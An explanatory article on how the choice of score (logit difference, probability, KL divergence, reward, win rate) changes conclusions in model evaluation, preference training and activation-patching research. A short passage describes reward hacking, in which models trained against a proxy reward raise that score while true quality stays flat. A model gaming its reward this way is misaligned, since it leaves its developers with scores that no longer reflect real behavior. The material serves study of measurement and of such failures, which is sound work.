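# How single-number scores of model behavior shape what alignment methods target

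## What does it mean to reduce a behavior to one number?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same prompt can therefore lead to different responses. A model's behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering its users, is a distribution over responses across a stated range of situations, so no single transcript can show it.

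Nobody can inspect such a distribution whole, so people who study, test or train models replace it with a score, a single number that they compute from the model's outputs to stand for the behavior. Interpretability researchers, who look for the internal parts of a model that produce a behavior, tend to use the gap between two of the model's raw outputs. Evaluators report the share of responses that fail some test, or the share of comparisons that a model wins against an opponent. Alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers or users want, usually raises a learned reward score while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. These scores often move together, but they can diverge, and a conclusion about safety can then depend on which one somebody computed.

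Every score depends on four choices: the situations sampled, the form of response allowed, the function applied to the outputs, and how the results are averaged. To measure a refusal rate, for example, the tester has to decide which requests to send. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a system's "outputs" might mean all possible outputs, those that arise in typical use, or those that hostile users provoke, and that a result applies only to the population the sample reflects. The tester also decides what form a response may take. On a multiple-choice test, the tester can let the model write out its answer or instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that formatting alone can take a model's performance from 60% to near zero.

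The tester then needs a function that turns outputs into numbers. It might be a search for stock refusal phrases, or a judge, which is a person, program or second model that decides whether a response counts as an instance of the behavior. Finally, the tester averages the numbers. A mean over single tries is a different quantity from a mean over the worst of many tries, and the difference matters a good deal for attack success rates (the share of deliberate attempts to elicit misbehavior that succeed). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the averaging step as part of the definition of what a test measures.

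### Scores computed from the model's own probabilities

A toy case can show how the common scores work. A model receives a request it should turn down, and it can refuse, comply, or deflect, for example by changing the subject. The toy case treats each option as a single token. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and the probability of a whole response is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

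The model gives each option i a raw number zᵢ, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to one. If the logits of refuse, comply and deflect are 2, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39. The model then refuses with probability 0.79, complies with probability 0.11 and deflects with probability 0.11. Now suppose some change, perhaps a round of training, raises the logit of deflect to 4 and leaves the other two the same. The exponentials become 7.39, 1 and 54.60, so the model refuses with probability 0.12, complies with probability 0.016 and deflects with probability 0.87.

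The probability of an option is the most natural score, but it can change even when the option's logit doesn't. In the example, the logit of refusal stayed the same, but P(refuse) collapsed because the logit of deflection rose and the probabilities had to sum to one. The size of such effects also depends on the starting probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to copying an internal value from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes, notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. A single logit is no better as a score, because it has no fixed meaning. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

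A logit difference avoids both troubles. The softmax denominator is the same for every option, and it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

zₐ − z_b = log( P(a) / P(b) )

In the example, the refuse-comply logit difference is 2 both before and after the change, so refusal remains e², or about 7.4, times as probable as compliance. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this score more than the others when scores disagree, because the parts of a transformer (the network design behind current language models) add their contributions together. A part can therefore easily raise a logit difference by a fixed amount, whereas its effect on a probability depends on what the other parts are doing. But the formula leaves out any third option, so the logit difference stayed the same even though deflection went from rare to the usual response. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a logit difference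 can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong one's fell, and that damage to the model can cause the latter.

The KL divergence takes in every option at once. It measures how far one distribution, P, is from another, Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The first distribution's probabilities weight the sum, so the order matters. In the example, KL(before, after) is 1.48 nats and KL(after, before) is 1.56. Training methods usually put the new model first. As Lambert explains, that order gives a large penalty where the new model assigns substantial probability to text that had very little probability under the old one.

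The KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is for better or worse. Suppose the logit of compliance had risen to 4 and the logit of deflection had stayed at 0. KL(before, after) would again be 1.48 nats and P(refuse) would again be 0.12, but the model would comply with 87% of the dangerous requests.

### Scores learned from preferences

To say that one response is better than another, a score needs information from outside the model. Most preference training gets it from people or other models who look at two responses and pick one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of somebody preferring y₁ to y₂ is

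P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. A developer fits a reward model by choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The assumption is stronger than it looks. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a case: if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real judges are under no obligation to comply.

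A reward model gives each response a reward score, and a language model's score is the average of these rewards over prompts and the responses it writes. Suppose the rewards in the example are 1 for refusing, −2 for complying and 0 for deflecting. Then judges prefer a refusal to a deflection 73% of the time, and a deflection to compliance 88% of the time. The mean reward before the change is 0.79 × 1 + 0.11 × (−2) + 0.11 × 0, or 0.57 using the unrounded proportions. After the change it is 0.09.

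Neither figure is very informative alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would fit the same choices equally well and give means of 10.57 and 10.09. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Two models can therefore be compared on the same prompts with the same reward model, because the arbitrary part cancels. Comparing mean rewards across different sets of prompts is much less reliable.

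A win rate skips the reward scale and reports how often a judge prefers the model's response to an opponent's:

win rate = E[ P(y preferred to y₀, given x) ]

Here E stands for the average over prompts x, responses y from the model and responses y₀ from the opponent. If the opponent is the model before the change and the judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the new model wins 38% of comparisons. Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone, and they make explicit that it depends on the prompts, the opponent and the judge. For example, if the judge instead always picks the response with the higher reward and tosses a coin for ties, the ranking of the three options stays the same, but the new model's win rate drops from 38% to 21%.

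### One change, three verdicts

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse-comply logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| P(refuse) | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| P(comply) | 0.11 | 0.016 |
| KL(before, after) | 0 | 1.48 nats |
| Mean reward | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Win rate against the old model | 50% | 38% |

Someone who uses the logit difference to check whether the balance between refusing and complying has shifted can report that the model is unchanged. A tester who counts dangerous answers finds about a seventh as many as before and calls the model safer. The people who supplied the preferences like a plain refusal better than an evasion, so by their standard the model is worse. All three readings are correct, and it makes no sense to ask which number is the real effect of the change, because each measures a different aspect of it.

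Other choices behind a score can affect it as much as the formula does. Even when the formula stays P(refuse), the result depends on the form of response. If the test offers only two options, refuse and comply, the old and new models both refuse with probability σ(2), or 0.88. If the models write freely but always take their most probable option (a common setting in evaluations), the refusal rate falls from 100% to 0%, while the compliance rate is zero for both. A tester using that setup would miss the improvement in safety, because the old model's 11% compliance rate appears only under ordinary sampling. The number of attempts also matters. The new model complies only 1.6% of the time, but someone who sends the request 100 times, in a new conversation each time, has about an 80% chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

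### From a concept to an instrument

Measuring democracy or ideology raises the same kind of problem as measuring safety, and social scientists have dealt with it for decades. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), written for political scientists, describes four levels that lead from a word to a number. The background concept is all the meanings that people attach to the word. The systematized concept is the specific formulation a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and the scores are the results. On this account, a measurement is valid when the scores can meaningfully be interpreted in terms of the systematized concept. Whether the researcher adopted the right concept is a separate and important question.

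Wallach and colleagues apply this scheme to AI systems and call the third level "measurement instruments", meaning classifiers, guidelines for annotators, and rules for combining results. In the toy case, "safety" might be defined as "gives no usable help with the requests on a stated list, in ordinary use". The instrument would be a sample of such requests plus a judge, and the score would be the 1.6%. Improving the judge could resolve a dispute about whether it can recognize a deflection, but not one about whether a deflection is a safe response, because that dispute is about the concept rather than the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go directly from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves the definition implicit in code and annotation rules, where few outsiders can contest it.

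A measurement can go wrong because of an assumption that looks like mere bookkeeping. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, retell a case that Human Rights Watch reported from the British benefits system. The system computed a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a rolling one-month window. A worker who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose support as a result. The error came from assuming that paydays and windows line up, not from a mistaken idea of income, and anyone who treated the computed figure as the worker's actual income would have missed it.

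Chouldechova and colleagues add a distinction from statistics between an estimand and an estimate. The estimand is the exact quantity a tester wants to know, such as the probability that a model complies with a request drawn from a stated distribution, as judged by an ideal expert. The estimate is the number obtained from a finite sample and an imperfect judge. Adding prompts reduces random error but not the judge's bias. An estimand can also be precise but irrelevant to safety, as in their example of defining bad behavior as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". They observe that most studies of deliberate attacks equate safety with refusal, and that critics increasingly question this. In the toy case, the choice of measure reverses the conclusion, since the model got much less safe by P(refuse) and much safer by P(comply).

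This vocabulary also helps explain why scores disagree. Wallach and colleagues recommend comparing the results of different instruments, a check they call convergent validity. If two instruments implement the same systematized concept and still give dissimilar results, at least one of them is flawed. If they implement different concepts, the disagreement may come from the concepts, the instruments or both. The rows of the table above are examples of this second case, and many arguments about which metric to trust probably are too.

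### When the score becomes the training target

A badly chosen score misleads the people who read it, and a training method that optimizes that score also changes the model to fit it.

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, does this with the reward score. Developers collect comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π₀)

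where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model (the model as it was before preference training) and β sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the model near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a single high-reward answer. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026. The objective has an exact solution,

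π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

with Z(x) there to make the probabilities sum to one. In the toy case this amounts to adding r/β to each logit. With the rewards 1, −2 and 0 and β = 1, the original logits of 2, 0 and 0 become 3, −2 and 0, and the model refuses 95% of the time. The same procedure would arrive at 2, 0 and 4 if the reward model gave deflection a reward of 4 and the other options nothing. Training would then have worked perfectly, in the sense that the model would be the best possible one for that reward.

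DPO, direct preference optimization, reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation above so that it expresses the reward through the model itself: r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x). The Z term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from pairs of a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂:

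loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) ] )

The term in square brackets is the change since the start of training in the log ratio of the two responses' probabilities. For single-token responses, this is the change in their logit difference. A developer who used only the pair "refuse preferred to comply" would therefore compute the same loss, log 2 (about 0.69), for the original toy model and for the one that deflects 87% of the time.

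The general hazard is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The usual short version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a language model's high score on the proxy (the reward that developers can compute) goes along with real quality early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the proxy, where superficial features dominate the score. In a legal reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy rewarded surface features of the model's answers. Over some 15,000 reward computations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed flat. In the second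 half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03, and the correlation between them stayed near zero.

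## Do different scores point to the same parts of a model?

Researchers also use scores to decide which parts of a model produce a behavior. A team that wants to remove a behavior, or watch for it while the model runs, has to know where in the network to act. Teams usually find out by changing one internal part at a time and measuring how much a score changes. If two scores point to different parts, the team's choice of score determines which parts it edits.

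### How activation patching works

A transformer consists of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's information separately. The numbers that a part outputs during a run are its activation. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

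1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the key words, for example to "The Colosseum is in", and records the output, which should now favor "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one part's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

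If the patch makes "Paris" more likely again, that part carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. Repeating the third run for every part gives a map of the model. The size of each effect depends on the score. Write r for the right answer to the clean prompt, r′ for the right answer to the corrupted one, and LD for the logit of r minus the logit of r′. The three usual effects are

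probability: P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)

normalized logit difference: (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

KL divergence: KL(P_clean, P_corrupted) − KL(P_clean, P_patched)

A normalized logit difference of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean result, and 1 means it restored all of it. Under any of the three scores, a negative effect means the part's clean activation pushes the output further from the clean result.

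Researchers can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this tests whether a part is necessary to keep the behavior, while restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient to bring the behavior back. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one of them has no effect, but restoring one does. If the job needs both heads, breaking one has an effect, but restoring only one does not.

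### When the scores have to agree

Each effect depends on how much the patch changes the logit of every token j, written Δzⱼ. For small changes, differentiating the three scores gives

logit difference (before normalizing): Δz_r − Δz_r′

probability: P(r) · [ Δz_r − Σⱼ P(j) · Δzⱼ ]

KL divergence: Σⱼ [ P_clean(j) − P(j) ] · Δzⱼ

where P is the distribution in the corrupted run. So the three scores are different weightings of the same logit changes. If r and r′ have all the probability between them, and the clean run favors r more than the corrupted run does, every line is a positive multiple of Δz_r − Δz_r′. On a single prompt, the three scores must then rank small effects identically.

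Logit difference and probability can rank a model's parts differently when other tokens have appreciable probability, because logit difference gives those tokens no weight. The rankings can also differ when the corrupted run has made the right answer rare, because the factor P(r) then shrinks the effect on probability towards zero. The approximation fails altogether for large changes, and averaging over prompts with different starting probabilities can also change the rankings.

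### Where GPT-2 recalls a fact

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed that language models recall facts in early-to-middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject (for example, the last piece of "Eiffel Tower"). Zhang and Nanda tested how much the evidence for that location depends on the score. They used OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. At each token position, they restored MLP outputs in five adjacent layers at a time and summed the effects across layers.

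Under probability, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens. Under logit difference, the ratio was only 1.22. Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the prompts differently, by adding random noise to the model's numerical representation of the subject. The ratios became 1.74 under probability and 0.77 under logit difference. A ratio below 1 means the middle tokens had the larger effect, so with this corruption the two scores rank the positions in opposite order.

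This is probably partly because probability exaggerates large effects. If an answer starts at a probability of 0.01, adding 1 to its logit raises the probability by 0.017, and adding 4 raises it by 0.345. The second change is four times as large in logits and about 21 times as large in probability, so a map drawn in probabilities has sharper peaks. Heimersheim and Nanda show something similar across the layers of GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The layer at which the model appears to find the right answer depends on the score. The answer's rank jumps at around layer 15, when its logit overtakes those of its last competitors, but its probability jumps at around layer 17, with a modest rise in logit difference.

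### Heads that probability cannot detect

The clearest failure comes from indirect object identification, a task in which the model is given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behavior in GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Two of the 26, numbered 10.7 and 11.10 for their layer and position, are called negative heads because they make the right answer less likely.

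Zhang and Nanda corrupted each sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They patched each head in turn, averaged its effect over 500 sentences, and counted the head as detected if that average was at least two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative heads, but probability missed one of them, head 11.10.

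Across the heads, the probability effects had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so a negative head was detected only if its effect was 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027 or lower. But the corrupted sentence had already reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so no head could have an effect lower than −0.03. To be detected, a head had to reduce the probability from 0.03 to 0.003 or less. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which missed the cutoff even though it reduced the probability by almost three quarters, from 0.03 to 0.008.

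A stronger corruption makes the problem worse. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither negative head using probability, but still could using logit difference. The table compares these cases with one in which they added noise to the second "John". The third column gives the calculated, not measured, effect of a patch that lowers the right answer's logit by 1, which changes the logit difference by the same amount in every row.

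| Corruption | P(right answer) when corrupted | Effect on P of lowering its logit by 1 | Lowest possible effect on P | Negative heads detected by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the second "John" | 0.13 | −0.078 | −0.13 | both |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 0.03 | −0.019 | −0.03 | one |
| Three unrelated names | 0.0005 | −0.0003 | −0.0005 | neither |

Noise leaves the probability more room to fall from its starting value, but under noise, head 0.10 also appeared harmful when measured by probability and KL divergence. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use and disrupts the head's normal function.

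Dividing the change in probability by the corrupted probability doesn't solve the problem either. An earlier study of arithmetic, by Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues, used a score that includes this ratio. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the score's very sharp peak in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and traced the sharpness to the tiny denominator, which magnifies every difference between layers.

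KL divergence has no such floor, since the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. Yet when Zhang and Nanda replaced only the first "John" and the first "Mary" with random names, they detected both negative heads with logit difference and neither with KL divergence. A floor can't explain why KL divergence missed them, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

The three scores agreed on the strongest parts of the model but differed on weaker parts and on those that oppose the behavior. In the experiment that changed "John" to "Mary", the same five helpful heads were found with all three. In two other tasks with replaced words, completing Python documentation and choosing a year later than a given one, the helpful heads found with probability were a subset of those found with KL divergence, which were a subset of those found with logit difference. Logit difference was not always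 best for finding parts that oppose the behavior, since in the year task a negative head was found only with KL divergence.

The choice of corruption sometimes mattered more than the choice of score. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", they found only one of three heads that copy the right name into the answer, whichever score they used. When they replaced the first two names instead, they found all three heads using either logit difference or KL divergence.

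### The case for logit difference and the case for KL

Suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally. It helps the model produce a name but does not help it choose Mary over John. The head therefore leaves the logit difference between the two names unchanged but raises the probability of "Mary". Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference partly for this reason. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer it, but they advise researchers to calculate many scores first, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and to treat agreement among them as stronger evidence than any one result.

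The same cancellation means that logit difference can miss a shift to some third word, just as it missed the shift to deflection in the toy case. It can even make damage to the model look like recovery. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that flattens the whole distribution lowers the wrong answer's probability most. Suppose the logit difference is d in the clean run and −d in the corrupted one. A patch that wrecks the model by making every token equally likely gives a logit difference of 0 and a normalized score of (0 + d) / 2d, or one half, so the broken model counts as half restored. Looking at the two logits separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise, or at the probability of the right answer would reveal the mistake.

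KL divergence covers the whole output, so it would also register this kind of damage. It doesn't require choosing a right and a wrong token, so it works where no natural pair exists. But it responds to every difference between the corrupted and clean outputs. If the clean prompt also makes "the" more likely as the next word, a head that restores "the" shows a positive effect even if it has nothing to do with names. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as tracking variation that researchers may not care about.

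In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) chose KL divergence because they wanted to automate the search. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with all the connections between a model's parts and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. The remaining connections form a circuit, a proposed mechanism for the behavior.

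Logit difference causes trouble in such a search because a circuit can score higher than the model it came from. GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 4.11 on the name task, but some circuits found by optimizing logit difference exceeded 15. Those circuits perform the task more strongly than the model does, so they are poor descriptions of the model. Conmy and colleagues found that rewarding closeness to the model's own logit difference was unstable. In one run the logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0, and whether ACDC kept a part depended on whether the circuit was above or below the model at that moment. With KL divergence a circuit cannot overshoot, because nothing scores better than an exact match.

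Conmy and colleagues also measured how well each choice of score recovered published circuits, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the name task, ACDC reached 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. On the year task, it reached 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with that task's usual score, a difference in probabilities. The two choices were about level on Python documentation, at 0.98 and 0.97. These results partly reflect ACDC itself, since a rival method that ranks parts by gradients did slightly better on the name task with logit difference (0.84) than with KL divergence (0.79). Conmy and colleagues also acknowledge that the published circuits are an imperfect standard, because the people who found them probably included some unnecessary connections and missed important ones.

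Zhang and Nanda detected the negative heads with logit difference, but ACDC never recovered them with that score at any threshold, because the two procedures use the score differently. Zhang and Nanda looked for large effects of either sign. ACDC was set up to keep the logit difference high, and deleting a negative head raises it, so the algorithm discarded these heads. With KL divergence, deleting a negative head counts as a departure from the original model. Even so, ACDC kept the negative heads only at a very low threshold, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not included in their circuit.

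The two recommendations suit different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Logit difference works well when a researcher has two well-defined answers and wants to know which parts of the model favor one over the other. KL divergence suits an automatic search for a circuit that behaves like the whole model, although a circuit that matches closely on average can still be the wrong one.

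### Comparisons from 2026

Later work has moved to behaviors with no single right token, where both recommendations are harder to apply. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, studied how models follow instructions such as writing an answer entirely in capital letters. They copied activations from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its untuned counterpart, keeping the prompt the same. For the late parts of the network, which turn an instruction into text, they tried both the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions and the similarity of the final layer's activation to a direction associated with following the instruction. The two scores gave "qualitatively similar" patterns.

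This is reassuring, but only for late parts of the model and for two scores that both measure closeness to the tuned model. Neither score was a logit difference. Sun and colleagues avoided scores based on particular tokens because a model has to follow an instruction throughout its answer.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, kept logit difference and adapted it to large sets of words. They asked which parts of four models are responsible for predicting a person after "The victim was examined by the" and a thing or event after "The victim was blinded by the". Their score was the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things. Before choosing this score, they also tried using only the highest-scoring nouns and taking the difference in average probabilities. They rejected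 the probability version because its values bunched together, and chose the full average because it covered both sets of nouns and was stable across models.

That comparison measured how well each score separated the two kinds of sentence but did not test whether the scores lead to different circuits. The researchers caution that their circuits depend on the score. The choice of score also affected the data, because they kept only the sentence pairs on which the score had the expected sign, between 45% and 50% of the total. A different score would have selected different examples before the search began.

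Averaging also changes what the score measures. The difference in average logits between two sets of tokens is the log of the ratio of their geometric mean probabilities, and it can have the opposite sign from the difference in total probability. If two nouns for people have logits of 5 and −5 and two nouns for things have logits of 1 and 1, the average difference is −1, which suggests that the model favors things. But of the probability the model assigns to these four nouns, 96% goes to the nouns for people. A circuit found with such a score explains the average logit difference between the two sets, which may differ from what the model usually writes.

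### Consequences for editing and monitoring

Probability is least reliable as a score when the behavior is already rare, as it often is in safety work. Suppose a team studies why a model gives a dangerous answer, using corrupted prompts that make that answer very unlikely. Heads that suppress the answer would then have almost no measurable effect on its probability, because it can't fall below zero. If the team judged those heads unimportant and removed them, it could weaken a safeguard without knowing it. None of these experiments tested that case, but the arithmetic is the same for a dangerous answer as for a name. A logit difference between refusing and complying would avoid this problem, though it could miss the parts that make a model deflect.

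Even when scores agree on a part, removing it may not remove the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual ones; in one study they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) therefore tests the effect of removing heads separately from the patching score, which predicts the benefit of restoring them. The researchers removed growing sets of heads and measured the change in behavior. In a similar check, the animacy study found that removing the 20 highest-ranked connections nearly eliminated the preference it had measured, while none of the other sets of 20 that the researchers tried had a comparable effect.

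The part of a model where a signal matters can also differ from the part where training stored the ability to produce it. Sun and colleagues compared activation patching with a method that copies a part's weights, the numbers set by training, from the tuned model into the untuned one. On the task of writing in capitals, activation patching pointed mainly to heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed to neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads ruined performance, but restoring them alone brought back little of it. The heads seem to pass on a signal that forms elsewhere. Editing such heads might block a dangerous ability while leaving most of its source in place, so a developer would have weaker grounds for saying the ability had been removed.

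A routing head may be a good place to monitor because the signal has to pass through it, but the location still needs checking under more than one score. In GPT-2 XL, a team using probability would have put its monitor on the last subject token. Using logit difference, the same team would have found that the middle tokens were nearly as important to monitor, or more so.

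## Does the best-scoring circuit reproduce the behavior best?

To judge whether a circuit found by a search explains a behavior, researchers usually measure its faithfulness, which is how closely its output matches the full model's when they replace every signal outside the circuit. They also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the higher-scoring circuit actually behaves more like the model.

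### How researchers test a circuit in isolation

A circuit can't run alone, because its parts take input from the rest of the model. Researchers therefore run the whole model on a prompt, leave the connections inside the circuit unchanged, and overwrite the signals on all the others. They usually replace each signal with the one the same connection carried on another prompt (resampling), its average over many prompts (mean replacement), or zeros (zero replacement).

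Resampling and zero replacement delete different information. In the name task, every prompt ends where a name belongs, so signals resampled from another prompt still carry the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to select the right one. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit also has to compute that a name comes next.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that the choice between resampling and zero replacement can change which circuit counts as correct. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so they knew its exact algorithm. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so a circuit can work without this connection under resampling but not under zero replacement. Conmy and colleagues had included the connection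 in their "true" circuit but searched by resampling, and their three search methods seemed not to recover the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues counted only the connections required under resampling, and had all three methods search over connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

The replacement method also changes the score of a fixed circuit. A common score for the name task is

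logit difference recovered = 100% × LD_circuit / LD_model

where LD is the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit. They had used mean replacement, overwritten the whole output of each excluded component, and treated each token position separately. When Miller and colleagues overwrote individual connections instead, the median rose well above 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean replacement, and so did overwriting every token position. Some combinations went below 0%, which means that the circuit favored the wrong name.

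A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing the percentage recovered. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 4. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100%. But the separate prompts score 200% and 80%, which average to 140%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit too. They also found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score despite large errors in both directions.

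*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a formula with a baseline:

faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(nothing) ) / ( m(model) − m(nothing) )

Here m is any score, and m(nothing) is its value when researchers replace every signal. A circuit that does no better than m(nothing) gets 0, and one that matches the model gets 1. This scale is easier to read, but the baseline still depends on the replacement method.

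### When the better circuit gets the lower score

A score can shift with the method and still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the ranking directly. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit naturally preserves more of the model. For each circuit S they computed a faithfulness score on 100 prompts,

F(S) = −E[ KL(P_model, P_circuit) ]

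and then a measure of behavior on 100 new prompts:

Q(S) = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the intact model

Q counts agreement even where the model is wrong. On the year task, Q is instead the share of answers that name a late enough year. The researchers measured Q by resampling, with three donor prompts for each test prompt, regardless of which replacement they used for F. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher Q has the lower F.

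Their first experiment used published circuits for four tasks in trained language models, rather than searching for circuits. They swapped anywhere from one component to 75% of the components for others from outside the circuit. Under resampling, KL misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. On the year task, zero replacement raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score had a Q about 26 percentage points lower on average.

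The second experiment used circuits from four automatic methods: ACDC; EAP and EAP-IG, which rank connections by gradients; and Edge-SP, which trains a mask that switches connections off. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared the distinct circuits it returned. Under resampling, KL misranked 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. In each misranked pair, a researcher who followed the score would have discarded the better of two circuits of the same size.

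The researchers then pooled the four methods and repeated the comparison with logit difference and with probability difference (the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong alternatives).

| Replacement | KL | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 18.0% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 38.2% | 39.9% |

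For comparison, tossing a coin would misrank about 42% of the pairs, because about 15% tied on Q and a tie can't count as misranked. All three scores do much better than that under resampling, but barely better under zero replacement.

Most errors under resampling were small. The median loss in Q from following KL was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. On a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300, so another sample of prompts could easily reverse the order of some of these pairs. The 18% rate therefore partly reflects noise in Q. Noise is a weaker explanation under zero replacement, where 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points.

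### Why agreement among scores is weak evidence

Computing all three scores gives a researcher only limited protection against errors, because the scores tend to be wrong together. Geng and colleagues made 15,948 comparisons between circuits from the automatic searches, across the three replacement methods. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of these (8.5%), compared with about 3% if the scores had erred independently under each replacement method. In ten small models that other researchers had built around a known circuit, all three were wrong in 3,019 of 45,267 comparisons (6.7%).

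The errors probably coincide because all three scores come from the same runs. If the replaced signals happen to disrupt the better circuit, they distort its whole output and therefore every score calculated from it.

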